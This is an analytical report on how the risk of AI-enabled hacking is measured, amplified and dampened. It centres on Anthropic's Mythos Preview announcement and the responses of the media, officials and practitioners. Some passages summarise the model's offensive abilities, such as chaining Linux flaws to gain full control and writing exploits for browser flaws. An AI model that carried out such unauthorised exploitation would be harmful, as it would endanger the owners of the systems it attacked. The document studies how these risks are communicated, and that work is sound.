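In a smaller invented case, researchers ask 1,000 adults in a country with 50 million adults how much they lost to online crime last year. Of these, 980 lost nothing, 19 lost $200 each, and one reports losing $100,000.

| | Sum of losses | Mean per respondent | National estimate |
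|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | $103,800 | $103.80 | $5.19 billion |
| Large answer counted as zero | $3,800 | $3.80 | $190 million |
| Large answer was really $10,000 | $13,800 | $13.80 | $690 million |

One person accounts for 96% of the headline figure, and an error of one zero in that person's reported loss changes the figure more than sevenfold. Overstated and understated losses don't cancel out, because a loss can't be less than zero. If all 19 small victims had invented their losses, correcting them would lower the total by only $190 million. The median victim's loss is $200 in every row.

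A few extreme survey answers can make estimated losses appear to rise or fall. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft and discarded two answers, one of them a claim of $999,999 for stolen intellectual property. It estimated losses at $15.6 billion, and the two answers would have added $37.3 billion. Keeping them would have brought the 2006 estimate close to those for 2004 ($47 billion) and 2008 ($54 billion), which may have included similar answers.

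Florêncio and Herley identify three problems with cybercrime surveys, which reinforce each other. Losses are very unevenly spread, so even a representative sample can contain only one or two of the people with the largest losses. Nobody verifies the answers. Victims are also rare, so if 1% of people are victims and another 1% falsely claim to be, up to half of the reported victims may be fictional. Victims of AI attacks are rarer still. If 2% of people were victims of online crime and AI played a part in a tenth of those crimes, a survey of 1,000 people would include about two victims of crimes involving AI, and neither would be likely to know that AI was used.

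They suggest comparing the mean loss with the median. A mean several times the median indicates that a few answers dominate, and they would discard any estimate published without a median or some other measure of concentration. In one set of complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre, the mean was $5,580 and the median $575. The median behind IBM's $6 million average for AI-enabled breaches would be worth knowing.

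None of this implies that cybercrime is small. Large losses occur, and a survey that misses them all will underestimate the total. In the slides for their talk, Florêncio and Herley pose the question of whether they think cybercrime is no big deal and answer, "When you don't know say you don't know".

### The hype cycle

Many people in technology expect alarm and enthusiasm to follow a standard curve, the hype cycle, which the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. The curve plots expectations over time, and Gartner divides it into five phases:

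1. Innovation trigger. A possible breakthrough gets publicity, often before a usable product exists.
2. Peak of inflated expectations. A few successes get attention, usually alongside many failures.
3. Trough of disillusionment. Trials fail to deliver, interest fades and some suppliers go under.
4. Slope of enlightenment. People work out what the technology is good for, and better versions appear.
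5. Plateau of productivity. Mainstream adoption takes off.

Railways and the internet fit Gartner's hype cycle well. Both went through a speculative bubble and a crash, then became part of ordinary life on infrastructure that the bubble had paid for. But reviews of Gartner's own records have not found that technologies follow the cycle consistently. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's data and reported "incongruences". The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended an earlier review by the investor Michael Mullany and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole sequence. Cloud computing and solar power grew without a crash. Of the technologies that fell into the "trough of disillusionment", about six in ten never recovered.

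The curve is also hard to refute. Gartner's analysts place each technology by judgement, and the trough has no time limit, so a failed technology can always be described as one that hasn't recovered yet. Anyone who says that alarm about AI hacking is "at the peak" is therefore guessing about the future, and the chart adds no evidence for that guess.

One idea in the model holds up. *More than the Hype* (Armour, 2017) treats the cycle as a blend of two curves, one for social excitement and one for engineering capability. Excitement and capability can diverge, and Mullany found technologies that "make progress when nobody is looking", as summarized in *Worth Reading* (2020).

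In June 2024, Gartner judged that generative AI had passed the peak of its hype cycle, mostly because companies weren't getting the business value they had hoped for, according to 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*. No model could then complete any of the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking challenges. Less than two years later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them in most attempts. Gartner may have been right about the business value, but anyone who took the disappointment as a sign that the hacking risk was fading would have been wrong.

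Even a short lull in press attention matters, because at the doubling rate that the institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows about sixfold in a year. This growth doesn't depend on press attention, so a rise or fall in attention is not evidence that risk is rising or falling.

### The GPT-2 precedent

People who suspect hype often bring up GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it worried about misuse, and at first released only a 124-million-parameter version. It then released larger versions in stages so that it could study each before releasing the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes this approach. The full model came out in November 2019.

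The danger looked modest by the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company reported that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next largest version. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding covered only the smaller versions, since the largest wasn't public yet. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

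Clark went on to co-found Anthropic, which in April 2026 limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, saying it was too good at hacking. This resembled OpenAI's warning in 2019, and in both cases the company could gain publicity by calling its product dangerous. But OpenAI had extrapolated from fluent text to harms that nobody had measured, whereas in 2026 a government institute watched Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network. Within months, attackers were using capable models on real companies.

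Delaying a model's release is also more useful now. Holding back GPT-2 gave researchers time to study it, but they had no list of things to repair before the full release. A model that finds software flaws produces such a list, and attackers can't later use the flaws that software makers fix first. OpenAI also couldn't take back GPT-2's weights, the numbers that make up the model, once it had published them. A company that only sells access to its model can watch for abuse and ban accounts, as long as nobody steals the weights.

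The comparison is most accurate about how long a restriction lasts. Other groups had released larger language models before OpenAI finished its staged release of GPT-2, and OpenAI acknowledged that determined people could build their own. Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so keeping a hacking model private gives defenders only that long to prepare.

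## How media and institutions amplify or dampen a risk

Within days after Anthropic decided to hold back Mythos Preview in April 2026, bank chiefs, regulators and corporate lawyers were discussing a model that very few of them had used. Researchers who study public reactions to danger call this the social amplification of risk. Their framework, which dates from 1988, also covers the opposite case, in which a serious danger gets little attention.

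### How the framework works

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues set out to explain why risks that experts rate as minor sometimes cause great public alarm and expense. One of their examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation that escaped was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. A risk estimate that multiplies the chance of an accident by the number of deaths leaves out almost all of these effects.

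The idea of amplification comes from communications theory. A message passes from a source through transmitters to a receiver, and each transmitter strengthens some parts, weakens others, and adds or drops a few before sending it on. Applied to risk, the sequence looks like this:

1. An event draws attention to a hazard. It may be an accident, but a scientific report or a regulator's resignation can do the same.
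2. The event sends out signals. A message about a risk can carry facts, conclusions drawn from the facts, value judgements and symbols.
3. Stations receive the signals and pass them on. They include scientists who assess the risk, public agencies, news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders, and people's own friends and colleagues.
4. Each station changes the signals. People ignore most of what reaches them, interpret the rest, compare their reading with that of their peers, and decide whether to act.
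5. The reactions have effects of their own, which spread like ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. They can reach sales, insurance costs, regulation and trust in institutions.

Kasperson and colleagues named four features of information that can amplify a risk: its volume, how disputed it is, how dramatic it is, and the associations its words call up. Even accurate coverage can amplify a risk through volume, because repeated stories draw attention to one danger and away from others. Balanced coverage may not help much, since it is unclear whether reassuring claims can cancel out frightening ones.

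People also react to what an event seems to suggest about future danger. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because people understand trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause far more because it suggests that nobody fully understands or controls the technology. AI hacking incidents can cause alarm for the same reason.

The effects of an event can spread to people who had nothing to do with it. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese in the 1980s, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25%. The reaction to an event can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants around the world shut down and restarted more often for safety checks, although those are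 the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

### Hazards that get too little attention

Radon is a standard example of attenuation, the weakening of a risk signal. It is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses, and breathing it for years can cause lung cancer. Kasperson and colleagues listed it with smoking, driving without seat belts and a natural poison in peanut butter as well-documented hazards that drew very little public interest. Radon makes a poor news story because it has no smell, no company released it, and it causes no sudden disaster.

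Some attenuation is necessary, because nobody could cope with worrying about every risk, but it can also let a problem grow. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes research that found muted public reactions to the American opioid crisis before 2011 let it grow into a national emergency, even as the warning signs increased.

Institutions can dampen a risk before any journalist is involved. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide in 1984, the public was worried about contaminated food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two routes, although it knew that fumes from leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical. Politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard about food and water from the start, but not about the air. Similarly, if an institute tests an AI model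 only on simulated company networks, its results give reporters nothing to write about hospital equipment, however vulnerable that equipment is.

### Tests of the framework

The main attempt to test the framework across many hazards used a database of 128 events, most from the preceding ten years. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response* compared each event's physical consequences with its media coverage, public perceptions, and social and economic effects. The researchers concluded that amplification substantially shaped the type and size of the effects. They also found that amplification was systematically related to characteristics of the hazards, which counts against the popular idea that the media choose scares largely at random. Renn and colleagues based a better-known 1992 paper on the same events.

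The analysis was observational, like the Cardiff research on health news, so it can't establish how much of the later harm the coverage caused. A frightening hazard may produce both heavy coverage and falling sales.

Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people amplified a risk as they passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain. According to the 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues, the messages became shorter, less accurate and less like one another over a chain of ten people. Reports of AI hacking tests fit this pattern, because the test conditions take the most words to describe and tend to be left out first.

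The effects of media coverage may also fade at different rates. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh, which found that heavy coverage of genetically modified food made people see it as riskier and less beneficial. Concern about the risks seemed to diminish as coverage fell, but people's view of the benefits stayed low for at least a year.

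More recently, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, analysed 271,854 American news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021. Most earlier researchers had searched for one topic, such as swine flu, which makes that topic look important because they looked at nothing else. Bryce and colleagues searched for general risk vocabulary instead and found 14 events that stood out from the background. They also found that COVID-19 reduced coverage of other risks, so a danger can lose attention without anyone deciding to play it down. The study did not measure what readers believed.

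That gap is common. The 2022 review counted more than 50 articles on the framework since 2003 and found that researchers had put more effort into measuring media coverage than into explaining how it changes people's minds. Most of the articles were about amplification, although attenuation is just as common. Roger Kasperson, the review's first author, helped create the framework, so the account is sympathetic, but he and his co-authors acknowledge these weaknesses.

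### Two objections

The most damaging criticism of the framework is that nobody can call a risk "amplified" without knowing how much attention it deserves. *It was like the Titanic*, a blog post by a risk researcher at Scotland's James Hutton Institute, traces this criticism to the sociologists Arie Rip and Steve Rayner, who both raised it in 1988. The framework has no scale and no midpoint between too much attention and too little, so calling a risk amplified can be a way of telling worried people that the experts are right and they are wrong.

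Kasperson and colleagues tried to prevent this reading by writing that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk, and that public reactions partly determine a risk's size. But they also introduced their subject as alarm over risks that experts consider minor, which treats the expert rating as the reference point. Each position is defensible, but it's hard to hold both.

Later researchers, including Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett, responded by dropping the reference point. They study how groups form views of a risk that other groups contest, and how each group shapes the others' responses. This removes the bias towards experts, but researchers can no longer use the framework to judge whether a reaction was appropriate, which is the limit the opioid researchers ran into.

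Claims about AI hacking are easier to judge in one respect, because they can usually be compared with a test or an announcement. The comparison doesn't settle how worried people should be, because that also depends on future attacks and on how much harm a society is willing to accept. A news outlet or institution can therefore amplify a claim and still leave its audience less worried than it should be.

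Critics also object that the framework predicts very little. It would have fitted just as well if the world had ignored Mythos Preview, with attenuation in place of amplification. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" in 1988 and left open whether it would ever yield predictions. The 2022 review concedes that it is not a predictive theory and defends it as a way to organise evidence and find hypotheses to test. That defence seems reasonable, as long as nobody cites the framework as the reason an alarm grew. The framework is most useful as a checklist of who passed a claim on, what they changed and what they knew.

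### What Anthropic announced on 7 April

*Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Mythos Preview and the programme for sharing it. The announcement set off the signals, though no attack had taken place. Kasperson and colleagues gave a similar case, the report that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, as an example of news that a new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared.

The announcement described specific flaws that Mythos Preview had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Mythos Preview had also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.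 The software's maintainers had already fixed all of these flaws, so outsiders could check the claims.

Anthropic then drew conclusions that nobody could check yet. It wrote that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". It also made the value judgement that the US and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI. The symbols were strong as well. Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase appeared as partners, and Anthropic refused to sell its best product, which is a more striking signal than a benchmark score.

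Anthropic said it restricted access to give defenders time to find and fix flaws first. It wanted customers to be able to use models of this class eventually, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards on a less risky model first. Many people shortened this to "too dangerous to release", which leaves out the plan to release similar models later.

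One claim became stronger within the announcement. Near the top, Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, "including some in every major operating system and web browser". Further down, it wrote that the flaws were "in every major operating system and every major web browser". The first version could be true if each system and browser had a single flaw, but without the word "some", the claim can easily suggest thousands in each.

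Most of the evidence was also unavailable, because more than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from the details of the flaws, so that it could later prove it had those details in April. This was responsible, but in the meantime readers had to trust Anthropic about nearly all of the flaws.

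### Officials came before the headlines

The dates suggest that frightening news stories did not push officials into action. Alpha Spread's *Powell and Bessent Raise Cybersecurity Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI* relays a CNBC report that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology chiefs about the security of AI models a week before Mythos launched. Anthropic had been discussing the model's hacking ability with US officials. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traces part of Bessent's concern to warnings about the systems that banks use to send money.

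On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks at the Treasury to warn them about the model. Two days later, Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) made the meeting public, citing two unnamed sources.

Press coverage then made the meeting sound a little more dramatic than it was. Bloomberg's headline was *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), but the article explained that many of the executives were already in Washington for a trade group meeting. OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks* summarised a similar account from CNBC. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, gave the calmest version on Fox News. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About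 Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported his explanation that the bankers were in town anyway and that Bessent wanted to be sure they knew about the risks. A meeting added to a planned trip is a weaker signal than an emergency call to the capital, though it was still highly unusual for two such senior officials to warn banks about one company's product.

The meeting itself soon became evidence of the risk. On 10 April, Good Morning America's *New Anthropic model raising alarm for cyberattacks* (2026) supported its headline by citing Powell and Bessent's meeting with the bankers. Five days later, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell sent out a memo, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), whose subtitle extended the warning from a few banks to every business by stating that the model posed risks "for All Companies".

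By mid-April, a company director might have heard the same warning from Anthropic, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, a television programme and a law firm. Kasperson and colleagues noted that people tend to believe a statement more when they hear it from several sources. But these sources weren't independent, because much of what they knew came from Anthropic. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, says the Federal Reserve had no access to the model for at least three months after the meeting, and that its new chair, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate in July he was still asking for it. The warning may well have been right, and other agencies had been talking to Anthropic, but the meeting was not a second test of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute had run its own test, which confirmed strong hacking ability on networks without active defenders.

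### The press and the sceptics

Some commentators went well beyond the announcement. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who called the decision to withhold the model a "terrifying warning sign" and said superintelligent AI was arriving early, "at least in this area". Friedman warned that if the tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist group and small country could hack any major infrastructure system. The flaws Anthropic had reported in widely used software are worrying, but a flaw in an operating system doesn't by itself let someone switch off a power station.

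Other outlets began covering the fear itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Fortune* article *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (2026) described an "industrywide panic", and The Week's *The fear over Anthropic’s new AI model Mythos* collected worried reactions. Stories like these increase the amount of coverage without adding evidence about the model.

The same *Fortune* article also included a sceptic, David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security. He argued that finding flaws had never been the difficulty, because companies already had many that they hadn't fixed. This is a good argument about defenders, but it applies less to attackers, who can exploit those unfixed flaws, especially when a model can also write the exploits. Lindner himself expected China to have an equivalent model within five or six months.

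Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, was more dismissive. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say" but admitted he had not tried it. Experts in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* took more moderate views. Peter Swire of Georgia Tech reported that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors saw the model as roughly what they had expected. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the British NCSC, thought it was a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world, and compared the undefended test networks to the world's worst goalkeeper.

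Reuters judged in a 20 May analysis that the early fears were looking overstated. One researcher with early access told Reuters that AI had already been finding more bugs than they could handle "for months if not years". Sceptics can use this to argue that April brought less change than the headlines implied, but it also means that a serious ability had existed for months with little public attention. Even if people overreacted to Mythos Preview, they had probably underreacted to its predecessors, and part of the April alarm was overdue. The article also reported that Google had just found the first major cybercrime group to use AI to discover an unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale.

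### Schneier's "PR play"

Bruce Schneier, a security expert whose blog many people in the field read, wrote in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* on 13 April that the announcement was "very much a PR play by Anthropic". He said it had worked, because reporters were repeating the company's talking points uncritically. He also suspected that OpenAI had restricted its own new hacking model partly to win back some attention.

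In the rest of the post, though, Schneier thought that the models really were better at attacking, because they could write working exploits without human help and combine several flaws. The security firm Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper models, which he took as a sign that the problem was wider than Mythos Preview. Finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack, which favours defenders for now, but he expected that advantage to shrink. He thought people who were panicking were "correct about the problem", even if nobody could predict the timing.

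Quoting only "PR play" makes a warning sound like a reassurance. An announcement can be both a PR play and a real warning, because a company can publicise a true result for selfish reasons. The investor Marc Andreessen suggested another motive, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer the model widely. The company's frequent outages and limits on customers' use at busy times gave this some support. But a shortage of computing power would not show whether the model could hack.

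Four days later, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by Schneier and David Lie, made a stronger complaint than the one about publicity, comparing the announcement to a "highlight reel". Anthropic reported that the model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, against two for its predecessor, and that security contractors agreed with 89% of its severity ratings. Anthropic didn't report how often the model raised false alarms.

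When a company chooses which of an AI model's reports to show experts, their agreement could be the same whether the raw output was excellent or mostly false alarms. Suppose a model flags 5,000 pieces of code and only 500 contain a real flaw. If the company discards the obvious mistakes and shows experts 200 of the best reports, they may agree with nearly all of them. Someone who ran the model alone would still face nine false alarms for every real flaw, and would need skilled people to tell them apart.

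Schneier and Lie did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and thought holding the model back was evidence that the company was serious. They wanted independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and paid access for outside researchers. These measures would help both sides judge the model more accurately, since a published false-alarm rate could have shown either the company or its critics to be wrong. Some later evidence favours the company. A Cisco executive told Reuters that the model helped experienced staff reduce false alarms, though Cisco was one of Anthropic's launch partners.

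Even careful critics can amplify a claim by accident. Schneier and Lie wrote of "thousands of vulnerabilities uncovered across every major operating system and browser", and an anonymous reader of the blog objected that this misquoted Anthropic. Their wording drops the "some" used at the top of Anthropic's announcement, but it is close to a looser sentence further down.

### Who amplified, who dampened, and what they knew

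In the table below, "amplified" means the station made the threat sound larger or spread it to a wider audience, and "dampened" means it made the threat sound smaller. Neither word implies that the station was right or wrong.

| Station | Effect on the signal | Evidence it had |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amplified | Its own tests, mostly unpublished |
| Bessent and Powell | Amplified | Officials' talks with Anthropic; the Federal Reserve had no access |
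| Friedman | Amplified | Anthropic's announcement |
| Good Morning America | Amplified | A source familiar with the bank meeting |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Amplified, from banks to all companies | The announcement and the bank meeting |
| AI Security Institute | Confirmed the ability, added limits | Its own tests |
| Schneier | Dampened the publicity, amplified the long-term threat | Published details and Aisle's results |
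| Lindner | Dampened | Long experience of flaws that nobody fixes |
| Marcus | Dampened | No access; other experts' views |
| Reuters, 20 May | Dampened | Interviews, some with people who had used the model |

Friedman and Marcus reached nearly opposite conclusions without using the model. Apart from Anthropic, those who had used it mostly took positions between these two, describing a real improvement with practical limits. These ten stations are not a random sample, and several of the early users were Anthropic's partners, so this is only a rough pattern. Still, it suggests that whether a commentator has tested a model is a better guide than how worried they sound.

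### Ripples

The effects soon reached people who had never dealt with Anthropic. By mid-April, German banks were consulting the authorities, and the Bank of England said it had stepped up its testing of AI risks. By early May, the White House was weighing rules on how companies release new models after safety testing, and in June the government used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two newer models. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* that America's largest banks were preparing for worst-case scenarios as well as trying to prevent them.

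Mythos Preview may also have drawn attention away from more ordinary dangers, as COVID-19 did in the news. Lindner pointed out that the model does little about social engineering, in which an attacker tricks an employee into giving away access. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, told Reuters that most threats still didn't rely on AI and that some ransomware attacks took less than an hour.

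But some ripple effects of the publicity reduced the physical risk. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the project's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company invited about 150 more organisations to join. Without the publicity, fewer of these organisations might have assigned staff to look for flaws. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and the early user who spoke to Reuters considered fixing flaws harder than finding them, because a hasty repair can break the system it is meant to protect.

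## What practitioners and policymakers conclude from the same result

Six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, security staff and officials were still drawing different conclusions from the same published results. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, described a "really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers" in a Reuters analysis published on 20 May. Evans called the model a real technical advance, but he thought the official response went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would carry over to real attacks.

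### How security staff read a claim

Security staff usually fit a new claim into the work they already have. Suppose a hospital's security team has 4,000 unfixed flaws on its list and time to fix 400 a month. News that a model has found thousands more doesn't change what the team does the next morning, especially when almost none of the new flaws has a fix yet, as with Mythos Preview. The team wants to know whether the hospital runs the affected software, whether an attacker can reach it from the internet and whether a working exploit exists. A headline about a model's general abilities doesn't include that information.

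That way of reading works badly when the speed of attacks changes. If attackers usually take 30 days to exploit a flaw after its fix comes out, the hospital can deal with its 400 most dangerous flaws in time, but if they take three days, it can deal with only about 40. The list is the same length in both cases, so a team that focuses mainly on length could miss the change.

Many practitioners also have reasons from their own experience to distrust claims about AI. In a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, 63% of practitioners saw significant shortcomings in AI that detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). About two-thirds said an AI tool had pointed their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. Whether vendors' AI works as promised was among the top concerns of both practitioners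 (38%) and security leaders (42%).

Someone who spends the morning clearing false alarms from an AI product will probably discount the next AI announcement. But that experience is a misleading guide to AI attacks, because a defender has to investigate each false alarm, while an attacker whose agent fails on eleven websites can move on to a twelfth.

### How officials read the same claim

Most officials have no list of flaws to check a claim against, and many can't test it. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked in government, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. One respondent described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Others worried that officials who depend on companies for expertise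 will write policy that suits those companies. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the report's conclusion that, without its own benchmarks, the government must take claims about AI "on faith rather than measurement". British officials were better able to judge claims about Mythos Preview in April, because the AI Security Institute had run its own tests.

Officials also increasingly get information from AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that in a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. The question covered topics in general, not hacking, but a chatbot's summary of a hacking test can also leave out the test's conditions.

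Fear of doing too little also matters. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) reported that lawmakers from both parties at a December 2025 congressional hearing on AI and cybersecurity were alarmed but unsure what to do, and added that acting too slowly might turn out no better than doing nothing. Separately, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst had written to the national cyber director urging continued coordination against the "emerging national security threat" of AI in cyberattacks. Such a letter takes little effort and shows that the senators raised the matter, without requiring them to decide first how large the threat was.

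### Surveys of both groups

Surveys of security staff don't fit well with the idea of calm practitioners and alarmed officials, which comes mostly from interviews. In a survey by the consulting firm EY, 96% of senior security leaders called AI-enabled attacks a significant threat to their organisation. *9 in 10 Cyber Leader Think Mythos Will Increase Cyber Risk* (Greenberg, 2026) reported on a poll that the security firm CybaVerse ran at a London trade show. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked 42 of their respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, detailed questions about hacking.

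| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bromiley | Security practitioners | 78% saw confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks in the past year |
| EY | Senior security leaders | 48% said at least a quarter of incidents were AI-enabled |
| Greenberg | 141 security professionals | 9 in 10 expected Mythos to increase risk |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 42 respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts | 57% expected AI to favour attackers; 90% rated AI-assisted exploit discovery a high or critical risk |

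Part of the difference comes from people answering different questions. Evans could agree that Mythos Preview will increase risk and still call the official response excessive, so a yes to that broad question is weak evidence that someone finds the alarm proportionate. The people Reuters interviewed were answering a narrower question, whether the model would immediately let attackers do things they couldn't do before.

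The attack figures should also be read with caution, like any count of "AI attacks", because investigators can rarely tell whether an attacker used AI. Bromiley's 78% combines 45% who reported confirmed attacks with 33% who only suspected them. The SANS report then describes adversarial AI as "already inside 78% of organizations". That goes well beyond the answers, because a phishing email that a filter blocked could count as an attack.

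How leaders spend their time and money may be a better sign of how worried they are. In the SANS survey, 95% of respondents believed attackers were using AI, but only 16% of leaders had shifted their priorities towards protecting against AI-enabled threats over the past year, while 63% had shifted towards using AI for defence. Some of that 63% may see using AI for defence as the best protection. The percentages suggest that the group of leaders was only a few dozen people.

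The national security respondents complained most often that the government is too slow. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another thought that leaders had concentrated too much on risk. These people are probably better informed than most officials, since the researchers recruited them through professional networks and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey's evidence about ordinary officials is therefore mostly the opinion of their more specialised colleagues. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the unrestricted development of superintelligent AI, supported the survey.

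Practitioners and policymakers largely agree that AI helps attackers. They disagree more about how much changed in April 2026, how soon the change would matter, and whether it called for anything beyond fixing known weaknesses faster.

### Experiments on belief

Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured how well officials judge uncertainty by collecting 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. For most questions, officials estimated the probability that a statement about military, economic or political affairs was true. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time.

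Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they stated and the truth, counted as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50% every time. They could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit to their scores.

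The officials also tended to believe whichever statement they were given. Friedman gave some of them a statement and others its opposite, for example that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or the reverse. The two groups' average probabilities should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. If the same holds for hacking, officials asked whether a model can breach a defended network will rate a breach as somewhat more likely than officials asked whether the network would hold.

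A short warning improved officials' scores. Some officials, chosen at random, spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, and they scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). That is a real gain for two minutes' reading, but the warned officials still did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. These were quick survey answers, and officials may do better with time, colleagues and a proper intelligence report.

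How a briefing expresses uncertainty can change what officials want to do. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, gave officials fictional military decisions and randomly described the odds in words, such as "likely", or in numbers, such as 65%. In a group of 199, officials given numbers were less supportive of a hostage rescue than those given words (4.52 versus 5.33 on a seven-point scale) and more supportive of waiting for more information (4.11 versus 3.14). In a second group of 208, who judged three kinds of decision, numbers made no clear difference to support overall but did lower it for the same version of the rescue.

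Percentages might therefore make officials more careful with AI hacking claims than phrases like "highly capable" do. That caution can be a mistake, because waiting for more information about a hacking threat can leave a system unpatched. In a second experiment, participants estimated the probabilities themselves, but percentages made them more overconfident than words did, especially those who were poor at the task.

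Officials may also ignore how uncertain a result is. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers, run through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The policymakers started out more certain that development programmes worked, although they said they knew less about them. When participants saw study results, they responded more to good news than to bad and paid little attention to confidence intervals. Vivalt's *Variance neglect* describes this inattention to confidence intervals as failing to account for an estimate's spread.

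A reader with this habit would treat Mythos Preview's three successes in ten as if they were 300 in 1,000. Three in ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, while 300 in 1,000 narrows the range to about 27% to 33%. How the preference for good news would apply to hacking is less clear, since an agency that wants a larger budget and a company that has just declared its network safe would hope for different results.

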